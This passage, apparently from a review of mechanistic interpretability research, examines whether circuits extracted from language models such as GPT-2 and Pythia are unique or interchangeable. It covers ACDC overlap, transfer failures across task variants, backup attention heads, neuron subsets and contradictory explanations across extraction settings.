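Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, removing attention heads damaged copying but not the memorised answers, while removing feedforward blocks did the reverse, so the two rules relied on different parts of the network. The overlap between ACDC circuits was 0.789 for the same rule and 0.211 for different rules. Edges specific to one rule did not help with the other (transfer efficiency was about −6%). The method can therefore detect two mechanisms, at least when they are this distinct.

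The researchers note that the control doesn't show whether the method would detect competing mechanisms that arise naturally in a large model. Their main experiment covers one family of models and one kind of variation in the input. ACDC also keeps or removes each edge for all positions in the prompt at once, so it would miss a difference between two bands that used the same edge at different positions. On a second task, making a verb agree with its subject, transfer efficiencies were 94% to 99%, but the researchers repeated only the main tests.

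They conclude that extraction is noisy and that several circuits can be sufficient for the task. They don't claim to have shown that the model has several independent pathways. Showing that would require removing alternative circuits from the full model, separately and together.

### Scores that include unselected connections

Many studies would have missed these differences because they test whole components rather than individual edges. For example, if ACDC selects one of an attention head's 200 outgoing edges, an edge-level test keeps only that edge, while a source-level test keeps all 200.

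In the largest model, the edges common to all conditions gave an accuracy of about 12% at the edge level and 97% at the source level, a difference of 85 points, compared with 22 points in the smallest model. Source-level scores are higher because information can travel along edges that ACDC rejected. A source-level test also can't distinguish two circuits with the same components but different edges, so it can hide disagreement as well as inflate accuracy.

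### When transfer fails

Transfer fails more often when the form of the task changes. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) extracted circuits for variants of four tasks in three language models. One task was indirect object identification (IOI), the name-completion task from the previous section, in which the model has to repeat the right name from earlier in the text. Variants changed, for example, the number of people or the sentence structure.

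In 43 of 136 pairs of variants, each variant's circuit worked on the other. In 86 pairs only one of the circuits did, and in 7 neither did. In one model, a circuit for recalling the first object in a list recovered 93% of the model's performance on that object but only 27% on the eighth. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits for indirect object identification (IOI), when extracted from single prompts, form clusters according to the prompt's format. Some differences between circuits therefore reflect real differences in how a model handles inputs, and these circuits can all be correct for their own inputs.

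Overlap is a poor guide to which case applies. Pairs that failed to transfer in either direction had a median overlap of 0.45, higher than the overlap between interchangeable copying circuits in the largest Pythia model.

Successful transfer also doesn't prove that there is a single mechanism, because a circuit can work in two conditions by containing a mechanism for each. Rai and colleagues extracted a circuit from a mixture of arithmetic problems and questions about which object is in which box. It recovered 92% of the model's performance on arithmetic and 70% on the box questions, although circuits extracted from either task alone worked poorly on the other. Most of its edges were also in one or both of the separate circuits.

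### Two circuits with almost no shared edges

Chen and colleagues searched for circuits that differ from one another. Their method uses gradient descent to learn which edges to keep, and penalises reusing edges from an earlier circuit. The circuits they looked for, which they call sheaves, must still work when every other edge carries zero instead of a signal from a corrupted prompt.

The two sheaves found for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 had 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both scored the correct name above the other name in every test sentence. They shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of the distinct edges across both. Random sets of these sizes would share about 46.

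Chen and colleagues argue that many mechanisms for the task are active in the normal model. But they tested each sheaf with the rest of the model switched off. When they removed A and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46%, about chance, even though 1,193 of B's edges remained. If A and B were independent mechanisms, as in the two-copy network, the model should still have been able to do the task using B. Either the 96 shared edges are essential, or other parts of the model interfere with B when A is missing.

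The search left only 11 edges common to all 20 sheaves for IOI, but these alone gave over 90% accuracy. Three of them, which form a chain from the input through the first feedforward block and one attention head to the output, gave 86.7%. When Chen and colleagues banned these three edges, they could no longer find a sheaf with more than 80% accuracy on the whole task.

They reject the idea that this chain of three edges is an indispensable core. Removing any one of the edges from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, although removing any two reduced it to about 31%. When they split the task by the order of the names, they found working sheaves for each half without the three edges. These results show that the model can do the task without any one of the edges, but not whether it normally uses the chain.

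The search objective affected how much the circuits differed. With another extraction method, the lowest overlap between IOI circuits was 0.064 when they only had to choose the right name, and 0.340 when they had to match GPT-2's probabilities for every possible next word. Much of the difference between circuits therefore comes from requiring circuits to reproduce only a small part of the model's behaviour.

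### What the theorem assumes

Chen and colleagues also prove a theorem about when faithful circuits with little overlap exist. It assumes that each edge adds a fixed contribution to the model's logits (the scores for possible next words), so a circuit's effect is approximately the sum of its edges' contributions. It also assumes that the correct answer leads by a margin $\gamma$ on every prompt and that pruning changes each logit by less than $\gamma/2$, so the correct answer stays ahead. Finally, it assumes that two sets of edges with little overlap make nearly the same total contribution.

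These assumptions supply most of the conclusion. If pruning can't change any logit by half the margin, the circuits are already faithful as far as accuracy is concerned. The remaining question is whether two suitable sets of edges exist, and the proof addresses it with a counting argument. Divide the possible total contributions into small boxes. If there are many more circuits than boxes, some box must contain two circuits with little overlap. For circuits with $s$ of $E$ edges, this requires

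$$\binom{E}{s} > K(1+V), \qquad K = \left(\left\lceil \frac{2sB}{\delta}\right\rceil + 1\right)^{D}$$

Here $B$ is the largest contribution of any edge, $\delta$ is the width of a box, and $D$ is the number of logits recorded over all the prompts. $V$ is an upper limit on how many circuits overlap too much with a given circuit.

The condition is hard to meet with a large set of prompts. In the proof, each attention head and feedforward block counts as one edge, so GPT-2 small has 156 edges and fewer than $2^{156}$ circuits of any given size. Since $K$ is at least $2^D$, the argument can work only if $D$ is below 156. With two logits per prompt, one for each name, that allows at most 77 prompts. The graph in the experiments has far more edges, so its limit would be higher. But a linear approximation is most reliable for small changes, and removing about 96% of the edges, as the sheaves do,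 is a large change. The theorem shows how different circuits could have the same effect, but the evidence that GPT-2 has such circuits comes from the experiments.

### Backup heads

The IOI task also provides direct evidence of redundancy. Earlier researchers identified three attention heads in GPT-2 small that copy the correct name to the output, and eight backup heads that can take over. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the correct name's logit normally leads by 2.57, and that removing all three primary heads changes this lead by only 0.28. Removing the primary and backup heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

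A search that tests one component at a time can miss both the primary heads and their backups. Backups compensate for the loss of a primary head and do little while the primary heads work, so both kinds of head seem unimportant. Gong and colleagues prove that such measurements on the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. They therefore measure each head's effect twice, with the primary heads present and with them removed, and rank heads by how much the effect grows.

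This ranking placed a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage lowered the 94% to about 40%, so the backups respond to the loss of particular heads rather than to damage in general.

As with the redundant mechanisms in weight decomposition, an explanation that includes only the primary heads is incomplete but doesn't have to conflict with one that also includes the backups.

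### Alternative neuron groups and the model's confidence

Whether a task has alternative circuits can also depend on how large an effect the researcher requires. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) studied two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King* (the intermediate step is Simba, and the answer is Scar). For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons, set their activations to the values they have when the model is asked only for the main character, and then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12.

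Across three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, changing all 12 neurons made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases. Changing 12 random neurons never did. In 17 of the 28 cases, changing either of two subsets with no neuron in common was enough to produce the same effect. This happened in 13 of 15 cases where the correct answer's logit had led by less than 4, but in only 4 of 13 where it had led by more. Yavuz calls the comparison exploratory because the cut-off of 4 came from looking at the results for one of the models.

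Adding up the neurons' effects could produce this pattern. Suppose each of 12 neurons reduces the correct answer's lead by 0.5. If the lead is 2, any five neurons reverse it, and the 12 contain two separate sets of five. If the lead is 4, it takes nine neurons, and any two sets of nine share at least six. Only the lead differs between the two cases, not what the neurons do. Yavuz found that the real neurons' effects were roughly additive, so separate subsets that change an answer needn't be separate mechanisms. Even when the model was confident, there might have been other such subsets among the neurons Yavuz didn't select.

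### Explanations that contradict each other

*Explanation Multiplicity* provides the strongest evidence for conflict. Mahale extracted IOI circuits from GPT-2 small using 15,840 combinations of settings, which included the search objective, how edges were removed, the measure of success and the prompts. Every option came from published software or research. Of these combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the chosen threshold. The median overlap between two circuits was 4%.

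A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about its size and the layers that contribute most. The most common statement, from 41% of the circuits, was that the behaviour comes mainly from early layers. The second most common, from 28%, was that it comes mainly from late layers, which contradicts the first.

Mahale also tested whether the circuits were interchangeable despite their different edges. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of the test sentences. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015. Mahale takes this as evidence against the view that the circuits are samples of one mechanism.

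But many of these circuits perform too badly to be rival explanations. A third have only ten edges. Accuracy rises with size from 51% to 95%, and guessing between the two names would give 50%. Circuits with near-chance accuracy will often give different answers, however many mechanisms the model has. Among accurate circuits, kappa depends on a few errors, which may come from what each circuit leaves out rather than from how the model works.

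The copying circuits may not differ from these as much as the two papers' conclusions suggest. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that pairs of circuits from models above 70M parameters agreed on 78% to 93% of examples. But the circuits' average accuracies were between 88% and 96%, which would produce agreement on about 79% to 92% of examples even if their errors were unrelated. The evidence for a shared copying mechanism therefore comes from the transfer and swapping experiments, not from this agreement.

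Circuit size also limits what Mahale's contradictory statements can show. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, statements about the main layers differed in 27% of pairs, versus 38% for random sets of edges. All the disagreement came from circuits with at most 2,000 edges. Circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges always led to the same statement, but so did random sets of that size, because they include nearly every component.
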